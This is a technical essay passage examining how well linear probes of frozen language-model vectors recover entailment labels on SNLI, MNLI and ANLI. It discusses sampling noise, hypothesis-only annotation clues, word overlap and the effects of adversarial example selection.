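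Model family matters more than size, since the three Llama models resemble one another more than they resemble OPT models with similar numbers of parameters. Nikolaev and Padó add that the best model is nearly always the largest of its class, especially with the cosine probe, and that only the biggest models have useful vectors for ANLI. The second claim fits poorly with the table, in which the smallest Llama model has the second-best score on ANLI triplets, ahead of the 7B and 13B versions. The most likely reason is noise, because that test set is small.

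The ranking of architectures changes again on another task. In the same study, Nikolaev and Padó trained similar probes to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are. The best correlation with the ratings was 0.77 for RoBERTa and 0.74 for both ELECTRA and T5, but only 0.56 to 0.58 for the decoders they list. So the T5 vectors do carry information about meaning that a linear projection can find. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that no architecture is best in general, and that how informative a model's vectors are depends on the task.

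### How much of the ANLI score could be luck?

ANLI's test set has 2,132 entailments and contradictions but yields only 117 triplets, because verified errors are spread over many passages and few test passages have both an entailed and a contradicted hypothesis. In the training data, however, 94,076 pairs yield 217,940 triplets, so Nikolaev and Padó must have combined each passage's hypotheses in several ways, presumably by matching every entailed one with every contradicted one.

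OPT 30B's best probe scored 0.701, or 82 of 117 triplets correct. Llama 3B's got 79 and ELECTRA large's got 77, so five triplets separate first place from third.

For a single run with accuracy *a* on *n* independent items, an approximate 95% interval is *a* ± 1.96√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With *a* = 0.701 and *n* = 117, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.78. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger because test triplets that share a passage or a hypothesis are not independent.

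A more serious problem is that 0.701 is the model's highest test score across all layers and projection sizes, which is how Nikolaev and Padó summarised each model. Picking the best run on the test set favours lucky runs, and luck matters more when the test set is smaller.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate for probes that have learned nothing. Each has an expected accuracy of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. The best of *m* independent probes will average about 0.5 + *z*(0.5/√*n*), where *z* is the expected maximum of *m* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *z* is about 1.5 for ten draws, 3.0 for 490 and 3.7 for 5,000.

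| Search over chance-level probes | Number of probes | Expected best on 117 triplets | Expected best on 2,132 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, all projection sizes | 10 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| All of OPT 30B | about 490 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| All twenty models | about 5,000 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

These are upper estimates, because the runs are correlated. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, and probes of different sizes trained on the same vectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the 490 runs are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The T5 results suggest that the correlation is strong. By the same formula, the best of roughly 900 independent T5 probes would reach about 0.65 on the triplets by luck alone, yet Nikolaev and Padó report that these models never beat chance.

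OPT 30B's 82 correct triplets are therefore probably more than luck. Even if the runs were independent, the best of 490 chance-level probes would score that high only about 0.4% of the time, and the best across all twenty models about 4% of the time. OPT 30B was also the only model reported to have stable results on this test set. But its true accuracy is probably below 0.70, because taking the highest score favors runs that were lucky as well as good.

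The other triplet scores on ANLI are much weaker evidence. If the runs were independent, the best of ELECTRA large's roughly 250 probes would reach 0.658 by chance about one time in ten. The occasional scores of 0.6 from encoders would be expected from guessing, because the best of ten chance-level probes reaches 0.6 at about one layer in five.

The cosine test gives much firmer evidence. With 2,132 pairs, the interval around Llama 13B's 0.613 is 0.59 to 0.63, and the best of 5,000 chance-level probes would reach only about 0.54. The decoders' vectors clearly carry a little information about ANLI's labels. Even ELECTRA large's 0.561 is higher than chance would easily explain, so the paper's claim that encoders guess randomly in this setting is slightly too strong.

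The drop is just as clear. In the cosine setting, Llama 13B's score is 16 points below the best on SNLI and 25 points below the best on MNLI, each with a sampling margin of just over two points. In the triplet setting, the drop from SNLI is 24 points, but with sampling error it could be anywhere from about 15 to 32.

The appendix also lists the same MNLI sizes for pairs and triplets: 261,775 training items, 6,692 for development and 6,703 for testing. Hugging Face lists 392,702 training examples for MNLI, with 9,815 in the matched development set and 9,832 in the mismatched one. The appendix's figures are about two thirds of these, as expected for pairs once the neutral ones are removed. The number of test triplets should be roughly half the number of test pairs, as it is for SNLI (3,247 triplets and 6,781 pairs). This is probably a copying error, and a harmless one, because about 3,300 triplets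 would still give a margin of error of only one point.

The figures also suggest that Nikolaev and Padó used MNLI's matched development set for development and the mismatched one for testing. If so, the score of 0.914 is for genres that were not in the probe's training data.

### Could the probe design have widened the gap?

A single vector has to hold more information for an ANLI passage than for a photo caption. Suppose a 56-word passage gives a bridge's length, architect, cost and opening year, 1932. The hypotheses are "The bridge opened before 1940" and "The bridge opened after 1940". They differ by one word, and neither mentions most of the passage. The model encodes the passage without the hypothesis, so the encoding can't be tailored to the detail that will matter. The probe then has to recover the year from whatever the vector retains.

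Averaging token vectors makes a detail such as a year harder to detect in a longer passage. One token contributes about 7% of the average for a typical SNLI premise and less than 2% for a 56-word ANLI passage. Changing "1932" to "1952" also changes the vectors of other tokens through attention, but the year's direct contribution still shrinks as the passage grows. Last-token pooling avoids this dilution, but it relies on the final word's vector to carry details from the whole passage, even though training only required that vector to help predict the next word.

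Boufouss and colleagues found a larger loss on ANLI when they replaced the text with lists of facts, which fits this explanation. But length cannot be the only cause, since MNLI's premises are more than 50% longer than SNLI's and yet its cosine scores are higher. ANLI's passages are much longer than either, however. Running these probes on ANLI passages cut down to the relevant sentence would test the idea directly, but no one has done this.

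Another mismatch is that distance and cosine are the same in both directions, while entailment runs one way. *Focus On Facts* describes entailment in terms of sets. If F(T) is the set of facts that a text T expresses, a premise T₁ entails a hypothesis T₂ when F(T₂) is contained in F(T₁). A small distance is a better indicator that the two texts express the same facts, or F(T₁) = F(T₂). When the researchers trained an embedding model for this kind of equality, accuracy on SNLI's entailments and contradictions fell from 87% to 70%, because leaving out a detail now moved a hypothesis away from its premise just as a false detail did.

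ANLI's premises are long passages with many facts that the hypothesis leaves out, so its entailed hypotheses are further from matching their premises in meaning than SNLI's are. The omitted facts push both of the triplet probe's hypotheses away from the premise, which partly protects its comparison between them. The cosine probe lacks this protection because it has no second hypothesis to compare with.

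Nikolaev and Padó acknowledge that a symmetric measure is not ideal for entailment, but note that it works well in practice. It does so partly because these tests leave out neutral pairs, and reversing an entailed pair usually produces a neutral one, as with the bakery that sold some bread. A probe can therefore score well by measuring whether two texts are compatible, without representing which one follows from the other.

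In the cosine setting, the matrix also gets about a quarter as much training on ANLI as on SNLI, because training takes five passes through each dataset and ANLI has 94,076 pairs to SNLI's 367,384. Training for the same number of steps on equal-sized samples would show whether this affects the scores. The adversary model also got most of ANLI's training pairs right, unlike the test pairs.

Models can often predict SNLI and MNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier that saw only the hypotheses. With three possible labels, it scored 71.4% on SNLI and about 60% on MNLI, compared with 43% to 50% on the rounds of ANLI. Encoding the premise and hypothesis separately may increase the use of such shortcuts. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) tested models on SNLI pairs with shuffled premises, so that the premise was unrelated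 to the label. A model that encoded the sentences separately still scored 50%, compared with 40.5% for ESIM, which aligns their words.

### Are decoders really better?

The results seem to favour decoders for NLI, at least with the cosine probe, but the comparison doesn't isolate architecture. Only the decoders used the last token's vector for pooling. The decoders in the table also have between 3 and 30 billion parameters, whereas BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have a few hundred million at most. And people wrote the ANLI examples to fool BERT and RoBERTa, two of the encoders.

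It isn't clear which way the pooling rule biases the result. Earlier work on decoders found that last-token vectors degrade faster than averaged vectors as text gets longer, which should have hurt Llama and OPT most on ANLI, but they did best there. Perhaps their size made up for it, or perhaps averaging hurts encoders more than decoders on long passages. Testing each model with both pooling rules would distinguish these explanations.

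T5's chance-level cosine scores are harder to explain. Its token vectors were averaged in the same way as BERT's, and the largest T5-efficient model has billions of parameters, so neither pooling nor size explains why it scores below ELECTRA large, which reaches 0.561. The difference is only six points, though, and both models score poorly.

Nikolaev and Padó call their accuracies a proxy for how informative the vectors are, not a measure of how well the models could do NLI, and say that different choices of pooling, loss or task format might lead to different conclusions. They also describe the results as a lower bound, since a better probe might extract more. That is reasonable for SNLI and MNLI, where sampling error is small. On ANLI's triplets, however, 0.701 is the maximum of many noisy scores, so it may well be higher than the accuracy the same probe would have on new triplets.

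### Later studies

No later study appears to have tested the same frozen models and probes on all three datasets, or even on two of them. Boufouss and colleagues compared SNLI with ANLI, but they trained their language model on the task. Other recent studies address parts of the question with newer models.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, Ramos Fernandez (2026) probed every layer of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the multilingual Tiny Aya using SICK, a dataset of 9,840 pairs whose sentences average about ten tokens. Linear probes recovered the labels best in the middle and later layers, where they clearly outperformed control probes. This agrees with what Nikolaev and Padó found for Llama and OPT, but it doesn't help explain ANLI's low scores, because SICK's sentences are even shorter than SNLI's captions.

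Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026) provide more direct evidence, in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, that decoders register changes of meaning. They gave four decoders with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters a premise and hypothesis together. In each of 1,800 cases, they changed the hypothesis in one of six ways, for example by negating it or replacing a word with its opposite, and subtracted the model's original vector from the new one. A linear classifier identified the type of change from this difference with 84.8% to 99% accuracy. In three of the four models, adding a matching direction to the vectors also shifted the predicted label.

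These accuracies are far above anything on ANLI, but the task is much easier. Subtracting the two vectors removes nearly everything except the edit, and a probe on ANLI has no unedited copy to subtract. The sentences are also short and synthetic, and the model processes the premise before the hypothesis. Still, the high scores make it less likely that decoders fail to encode negation or opposites.

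*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) offers a way to choose a layer without picking the best of many scores. The study probed Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on 24 tasks and compared each model's best layer with a point fixed in advance, 60% of the way through the network. The fixed point beat the final layer on 21 of the 24 tasks. A replication on ANLI could fix the layer in the same way, or choose it on the development set, and use the 2,132 pairs instead of the 117 triplets. Its score would probably be lower than the best of 490 runs, but the ordinary confidence interval would apply.

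## How much can be solved without comparing the two sentences?

Many hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI contain clues to their labels. A probe that uses these clues can score well above chance without comparing a hypothesis with its premise. The clues are weaker in ANLI, so they may explain part of the gap in scores between the datasets.

### How the clues got there

Suppose a worker sees the caption "A man plays the guitar on a stage" and has to write a false description. The worker can write "Nobody is playing" or "The man is sleeping", and use the same method for the next caption. The quickest way to write a true description is to drop a detail or replace "guitar" with "instrument". To write one that might be true, the worker can keep the caption and add a motive, such as that the man is playing to earn money for his family.

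In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found all of these habits in SNLI. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones tend to add details ("tall", "sad", "favorite") and reasons ("because"). Contradictions tend to contain "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity. They also tend to contain "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example about two dogs in a field used "animals" and "outdoors" in the true description and added "to catch a stick" in the one that might be true.

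Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, probably because workers wrote the entailed ones by deleting words from the caption.

Some words in the hypothesis are very reliable clues to the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 52 uses of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all of them in contradictions, and 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. MNLI's clues are weaker. According to *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, the most predictive word pair in SNLI, "nobody is", favours contradiction by 222 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for the most predictive pair in MNLI, "and never". Each clue appears in only a small share of hypotheses, so a classifier must combine many of them.

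### Classifiers that never see the premise

In 2018, three groups independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, which classifies text by its single words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak and colleagues used InferSent, a neural sentence encoder developed by Conneau and colleagues. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used naive Bayes, which ignores word order and multiplies together each word's frequency under a given label.

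| Accuracy with three labels | SNLI | MNLI matched / mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% / 35.2% |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% | not tested |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% / 52.3% |
| InferSent (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% / 55.2% |

Naive Bayes does nearly as well on SNLI as the neural network, so most of the clues are individual words.

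Tsuchiya and Poliak et al. both also tested SICK, whose sentences come partly from the same photo captions as SNLI's. Their hypothesis-only classifiers did no better on SICK than always answering "neutral", which is right 57% of the time. SICK's creators altered existing sentences with hand-written rules instead of asking workers to invent hypotheses, and Tsuchiya suggests that this may explain the difference. It probably does in part, but SICK has only 4,500 training pairs to SNLI's 550,000, so the classifiers also had much less chance to learn weak clues.

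These accuracies are for three labels, while Nikolaev and Padó's probes choose between two, but a two-label score can be estimated from Tsuchiya's results. Of the 6,605 SNLI test pairs labeled entailment or contradiction, naive Bayes chose the right label for 4,243, the opposite label for 1,291 and neutral for 1,071. Counting half of the neutral answers as right gives an accuracy of 72%, and leaving them out gives 77%. The best cosine probe on SNLI scored 77.3%, using vectors from a model with 30 billion parameters. That score alone is little reason to think the probe compares the two sentences.

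### The same test on ANLI

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI together, once with both texts and once with only the hypotheses.

| Test set | Premise and hypothesis | Hypothesis only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6% | 71.4% | 21.2 |
| MNLI matched | 91.0% | 60.2% | 30.8 |
| ANLI round 1 | 73.8% | 49.7% | 24.1 |
| ANLI round 2 | 48.9% | 46.3% | 2.6 |
| ANLI round 3 | 44.4% | 42.8% | 1.6 |

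In rounds 2 and 3, the premise barely improves this model's score. The test sets have 1,000 and 1,200 examples, so each score has a margin of error of about three points, and the true benefit could be zero.

The best models of the time couldn't beat a hypothesis-only classifier on ANLI's test examples. Nie and colleagues reasoned that either the test examples are very difficult or ANLI's training data is poor. To check the training data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone. It scored about 86% on MNLI, as high as a BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI, which together have almost six times as many examples as ANLI. They concluded that the training data is good and that the difficulty of the test examples explains the result.

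ANLI still contains clues, however. The hypothesis-only model beats the 33% expected from guessing by 9 to 16 points. Nie and colleagues accept that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses, such as more negation in contradictions. But the clues differ from those in the older datasets. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three rounds, no better than guessing. This is expected because the adversary models had learned SNLI's and MNLI's clues. They would usually have labelled a contradiction with an obvious "nobody" in it correctly, which would have kept it out of the test set.

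Rescaling for chance makes these results roughly comparable with those of the cosine probes. The hypothesis-only RoBERTa's rescaled accuracy is 0.57 on SNLI, 0.40 on MNLI and 0.19 on ANLI as a whole, while the best cosine probes' rescaled scores are 0.55, 0.72 and 0.23. On SNLI and ANLI, the probes do about as well as a model that never sees the premise. The little information the decoders' vectors contain about ANLI's labels could therefore come largely from the hypotheses.

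On MNLI, the probe does much better than the hypothesis-only model, so it probably compares the two sentences. If clues in the hypotheses determined the cosine scores, SNLI would also be easier than MNLI, but it is nearly nine points harder.

### How a triplet probe can exploit a clue

Suppose the triplet probe's matrix *M* reduces every vector to a single number, 1 if the text contains a negation and 0 otherwise. SNLI's premises almost never contain a negation, so nearly all of them map to 0. "Nobody is playing" is then at distance 1 from both the caption about the guitarist and a caption about an empty street. Although the probe computes a distance between two texts, for nearly all pairs that distance depends only on the hypothesis.

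Let *a* be the share of contradictions that contain the clue and *b* the share of entailed hypotheses that do, and suppose the two occur independently. The probe is right when only the contradiction contains the clue, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*). It is wrong when only the entailed hypothesis contains it. When both do or neither does, the distances are equal, and the probe is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore

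*a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

In an invented dataset, 40% of contradictions and 5% of entailed hypotheses contain a negation. A probe that relies only on negation gets 38% of triplets right because of this clue. It also gets half of the 59% that are ties, where both hypotheses or neither contain a negation, so its accuracy is 67.5%. If 15% of contradictions and 12% of entailed hypotheses contain a negation instead, its accuracy is 51.5%. The score drops by 16 points even though the model and the projection are the same and the probe doesn't compare the two sentences in either case.

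The clue is less useful when premises contain it too. If a share *q* of premises contain a negation, regardless of what the hypotheses contain, accuracy is ½ + (1 − 2*q*)(*a* − *b*)/2. With *q* at 15%, roughly the rate in MNLI, accuracy in the first example falls from 67.5% to about 62%.

A real projection could combine many clues into one score for how much a hypothesis resembles a contradiction. The probe would be right whenever the contradicted hypothesis scored higher than the other. Ranking two hypotheses is easier than labelling one. If the scores for each label follow bell curves of equal width, and a cut-off labels 75% of single hypotheses correctly, the same scores will rank 83% of pairs correctly. By this estimate, a triplet probe could reach about 83% on SNLI using the clues that Tsuchiya's naive Bayes classifier found, and more using those found by a stronger hypothesis-only classifier.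 The best real probe scored 94%. Nikolaev and Padó didn't run a hypothesis-only baseline, so it isn't clear how much of that score requires the premise.

The cosine probe can use the same clues. If *M* gives texts with a negation the value −1 and all others +1, the cosine between a premise without a negation and a hypothesis with one is −1. The probe therefore labels the pair a contradiction.

### Word overlap

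Hypothesis-only classifiers can't detect clues that depend on both texts. The best known is word overlap. Gururangan and colleagues found that in SNLI, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments, but in only 0.2% of neutral pairs and contradictions. They saw a similar pattern in MNLI.

Word overlap especially helps a probe based on distance. When a vector is the average of a text's token vectors, two texts with mostly the same words have similar averages. Deleting "on a stage" from the guitarist's caption usually changes the average less than replacing "plays the guitar" with "is sleeping". The entailed hypothesis may then be nearer to the premise than the other one even before the probe is trained. The probe does compare the two texts, but by their vocabulary more than their meaning.

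*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test of whether models rely on overlap. It targets three rules that a model might learn. Each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Rule: the premise entails… | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
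| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd.

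"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, most of their scores were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT always answered entailment when the subject and object had changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

MNLI's training set does little to discourage a model from using the overlap rule, which predicts entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The set has 2,158 examples that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with another simple rule.

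HANS shows that these models learned a bad rule, but it doesn't show how much the rule raises their MNLI scores. Examples with complete overlap make up less than 1% of MNLI's training set. Partial overlap is likely to be much more common, and it probably matters more for the probes.

Word overlap may help less on ANLI, because writers could fool a model that relied on it. One passage in the development set defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" takes most of its words from the passage, and the target model predicted entailment, but the label is contradiction. Another passage describes a journalist's assassination, and the hypothesis says that another individual "laid waste to" him. The target model predicted neutral, but the label is entailment, even though the key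 words don't match. Nie and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is.

### Does a model use the clues that are there?

A hypothesis-only score shows what a classifier can learn from the hypothesis alone. A model that also sees the premise might use the premise instead. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by editing SNLI premises. They selected examples that a simple classifier had labelled correctly, usually a sign of strong clues, and changed the premise so that a different label became correct. In one example, a little girl walks an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the edited version, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is an entailment.

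A RoBERTa model with access to both sentences predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% for neutral examples that became entailments. Its average accuracy was 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. The model clearly uses the premise, since a classifier using only the hypothesis would have predicted the original labels. But the drop in accuracy suggests that clues in the hypothesis still influence it, unless the edited examples are harder.

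In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) took examples where a model had predicted entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with one from another example. The two texts were then usually unrelated, so the model should have switched to neutral. Twelve models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases. On RTE, where the hypotheses contain fewer clues to the label, models changed their answer in at least 97% of cases.

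Strong clues don't always lead models to keep their answers after a swap. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a classifier given only part of the input scored very well, but models given all of it still changed their answers after nearly every swap. Training can also make models more responsive to swaps. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labelled neutral to the MNLI training data, the share of answers that one model changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI remained at 89.3%. That model evidently didn't need the clues to score well. However, a model that relies on word overlap would pass the test easily, because randomly paired texts share few words.

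These models all read the premise and hypothesis together and adjusted their weights during training. Nikolaev and Padó's language models encoded each text separately and never trained on the labels, so only the probe could have learned to use the clues. Two experiments suggest that encoding the texts separately increases reliance on clues. In the shuffled-premise test from *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, the model that encoded sentences separately kept more of its accuracy than ESIM did. Tsuchiya found a similar difference after replacing every word of the premise with a symbol for an unknown word. Accuracy fell from 77% to 54% for a network that encoded the sentences separately, and from 81% to 49% for one that read the hypothesis after the premise. These were small networks from before BERT, and premises made of unknown words are unlike anything they had seen in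 training. But it is hard to compare two sentences once each has been reduced to a vector, so a model that does this poorly would plausibly rely more on the hypothesis.

### Recent work on rewording and transfer

In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) reworded SNLI and MNLI examples without trying to remove the clues. They replaced a word that the premise and hypothesis shared, such as "girl", with another word that language models gave at least as high a probability in that position. They made the same replacement in both sentences, which should leave the label, the sentence structure and the amount of overlap unchanged. Each original example had at least 20 such variants.

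Models were about as accurate on individual variants as on the originals. The researchers also counted an example as solved only if a model got a minimum share of its variants right. For most models, this score fell below accuracy on the originals once the minimum was above roughly 50%, which the researchers interpret as poor generalisation.

That threshold is weaker evidence than it seems. Averaged over every possible minimum, the stricter score equals ordinary accuracy on the variants. If a model gets some but not all of an example's variants right, the stricter score must therefore start above ordinary accuracy and fall below it as the minimum rises. Zgreabăn and colleagues report that when models got the original right, they got 97% of its variants right. The results show that the models are inconsistent, but the inconsistency looks fairly mild.

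MERGE can't show whether models depend on clues in the hypothesis, because its variants keep most of those clues. Hypothesis-only classifiers still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MNLI variants.

Moving a model to another dataset has a much larger effect. In *MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 90% on MNLI but 57% on SICK, no better than always answering "neutral". One trained on SICK scored 91% on SICK but 53% on MNLI. The researchers attribute such drops partly to overfitting on dataset-specific clues. But SICK and MNLI also differ in their text and in how people labelled it, so a model could learn one dataset properly and still fail on the other.

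Researchers are still trying to train models that ignore the clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only ELECTRA model as the biased model. Product-of-experts training multiplies the main model's predictions by the biased model's, so the main model gains little from learning what the biased one already captures.

### How to check the probes

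*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges that look for errors in other AI systems' work, repeats the general caution that a successful partial-input baseline shows only that a clue exists. Several fairly simple tests would show whether Nikolaev and Padó's probes use such a clue.

The most direct check is to shuffle the premises. A researcher would train the triplet probe as usual, then test it with each pair of hypotheses matched to a random premise. A probe that relies on the premise should drop to about 50%, while one that relies on clues in the hypotheses should keep most of its score. On SNLI, a result slightly above 50% would be no cause for concern, because an entailed hypothesis such as "People are outside" is true of many photographs. When Elazar and colleagues inspected 50 randomly matched SNLI pairs, only 70% were neutral, so they dropped SNLI from their study.

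Another option is SNLI-Hard, the part of the SNLI test set that fastText got wrong when it saw only the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found that ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy part and 71.3% on the hard part, and two other models showed similar gaps. Newer models lose less accuracy on the hard part. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a RoBERTa model scored 92.6% on all of SNLI and 84.7% on SNLI-Hard. The hard part still contains clues, but some are misleading. For example, removing the contradictions that fastText identified from the word "no" leaves that word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. SNLI-Hard is therefore a demanding test for a probe, since one that relied entirely on the same clues as fastText would score below chance.

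SNLI-Hard also can't rule out every clue. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. For example, if that noun is "camera", a hypothesis about a child crying is probably a contradiction, because children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it. Likewise, a low hypothesis-only score on ANLI doesn't exclude clues that involve both texts.

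Balanced subsets avoid some of these problems. A researcher could keep only triplets in which both hypotheses contain a negation or neither does, and match the two hypotheses for length and overlap with the premise. These triplets are the ties in the worked example above, where the clue does not help to choose between the hypotheses. ANLI's 117 test triplets are too few to divide further, but its 2,132 pairs might be enough.

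*Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* balanced SNLI's training data by removing the 20% of examples whose hypotheses revealed the most about the label. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 64% to 56%, while ESIM's accuracy with both sentences fell only from 88% to 85%. Removing a random 20% also lowered hypothesis-only accuracy, to 59%, so the choice of examples accounts for only part of the drop.

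Shuffling and balancing could reuse the stored vectors, so neither would need new runs of the language models. A further test would require encoding some new sentences. *Auditing Failure Attribution* moves a single cue while leaving the actual error in place, so any change in a judge's answer must come from the cue. For NLI, a researcher could similarly reword "Nobody is playing" as "The guitarist is taking a break", which still contradicts the caption but has no negation, and check whether the probe still ranks it as the contradiction.

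## What happens to a test that keeps only examples a model got wrong?

Clues in the hypotheses can make scores on SNLI and MNLI too high. Scores on ANLI may be too low because its development and test sets contain only examples that an adversary model got wrong. Selecting examples this way makes the test harder for the adversary than the full set of examples it was drawn from, and usually harder for similar models too, however good they are overall.

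### How selection changes a score

Suppose models A and B each get 900 of 1,000 examples right, and a researcher builds a new test from the 100 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on it. If the two models' errors are independent, B gets about 10 of the 100 wrong and scores 90%, the same as before. If B shares 60 of A's errors, it scores 40%. In general, B's score on the new test is

1 − (number of examples both models get wrong) / (number of examples A gets wrong).

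B's performance on the other 900 examples doesn't affect its score on the new test. Suppose a third model, C, gets only 850 of the original examples right but shares just 30 of A's errors. It scores 70% on the new test, 30 points more than B, although it makes 50% more errors on the full set. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that researchers could exploit this to top the leaderboard with a model that makes different errors from the adversary's rather than fewer, for example by pretraining it on none of the adversary's pretraining text.

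Two models can share errors without having the same quirks. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 examples are hard, and A and B each get a random half of them right. Both always get the 800 easy examples right, so each is again 90% accurate. The new test keeps only A's errors, which are all hard examples, so B scores about 50% on it. We can't tell from that score alone whether B dropped from 90% because it resembles A or just because the easy examples are gone.

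### Adversary models on their own rounds

Nie and colleagues tested each adversary on the examples that people had written against it. BERT necessarily scored 0.0% on round 1, because the test kept only examples it had gotten wrong. The RoBERTa adversaries scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, below the 33% expected from random guessing. These scores can be above zero because each adversary was an ensemble, and one member may get right an example that another got wrong.

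A second member of the ensemble got only about one in five of these examples right. If the members had made independent errors, it would have got most of them right, since the round 2 ensemble disagreed with the writer on only 17% of all examples in that round. Nie and colleagues conclude that the writers had found weaknesses of this class of model rather than of a single network.

A model that had learned nothing would guess and get a third of the examples right. The models used to select these examples score below that because they have learned patterns that systematically lead them to assign a wrong label.

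The effect is strong enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Nie and colleagues trained both BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on every test set.

| Test set | Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | none | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI matched | none | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| ANLI round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| ANLI round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| ANLI round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

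RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on SNLI and MNLI, but BERT scores higher on ANLI rounds 2 and 3, whose examples people wrote to fool RoBERTa models. The round 2 difference could be chance, but the round 3 difference, nearly seven points on 1,200 examples, almost certainly isn't. Unlike the RoBERTa model tested here, the ones people tried to fool had also been trained on FEVER and earlier ANLI rounds, so the disadvantage extends to models closely related to those used to collect the examples.

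### Filtering SNLI and MNLI with eighteen models

ANLI had only two kinds of adversary. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, compared 18 models, most of them encoders, by filtering existing datasets instead of collecting new examples. Their method, AFLite, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the adversary on a tenth of the training data and use it to compute a vector for every example.
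2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of these vectors.
3. Delete the examples whose labels most of the classifiers predict correctly.
4. Repeat with what is left until few examples are being deleted.

The filter therefore uses something very like probes. It keeps an example if simple functions of the adversary's vectors fail to predict its label. Unlike Nikolaev and Padó's models, the adversary models had some fine-tuning on the task. Phang and colleagues filtered the SNLI and MNLI validation sets once with each model, then tested separate copies of all 18 models, fine-tuned on the full training data, on the examples that remained.

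Most of the models score between 80% and 90% on the whole MNLI validation set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of the encoder DeBERTa, none scores above 45%. The remaining examples were written by the same workers under the same instructions as the rest of MNLI, so selection alone can produce a large drop. After rescaling for chance, the best model falls from 0.86 to at most 0.18. The best cosine probes in Nikolaev and Padó's study fall from 0.72 on MNLI to 0.23 on ANLI.

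That doesn't prove that selection caused the probes' drop. AFLite filters repeatedly with many classifiers, which is harsher than keeping whatever one model got wrong, and ANLI differs from MNLI in other ways, including its longer passages and harder inferences. But selection alone could explain a gap of this size.

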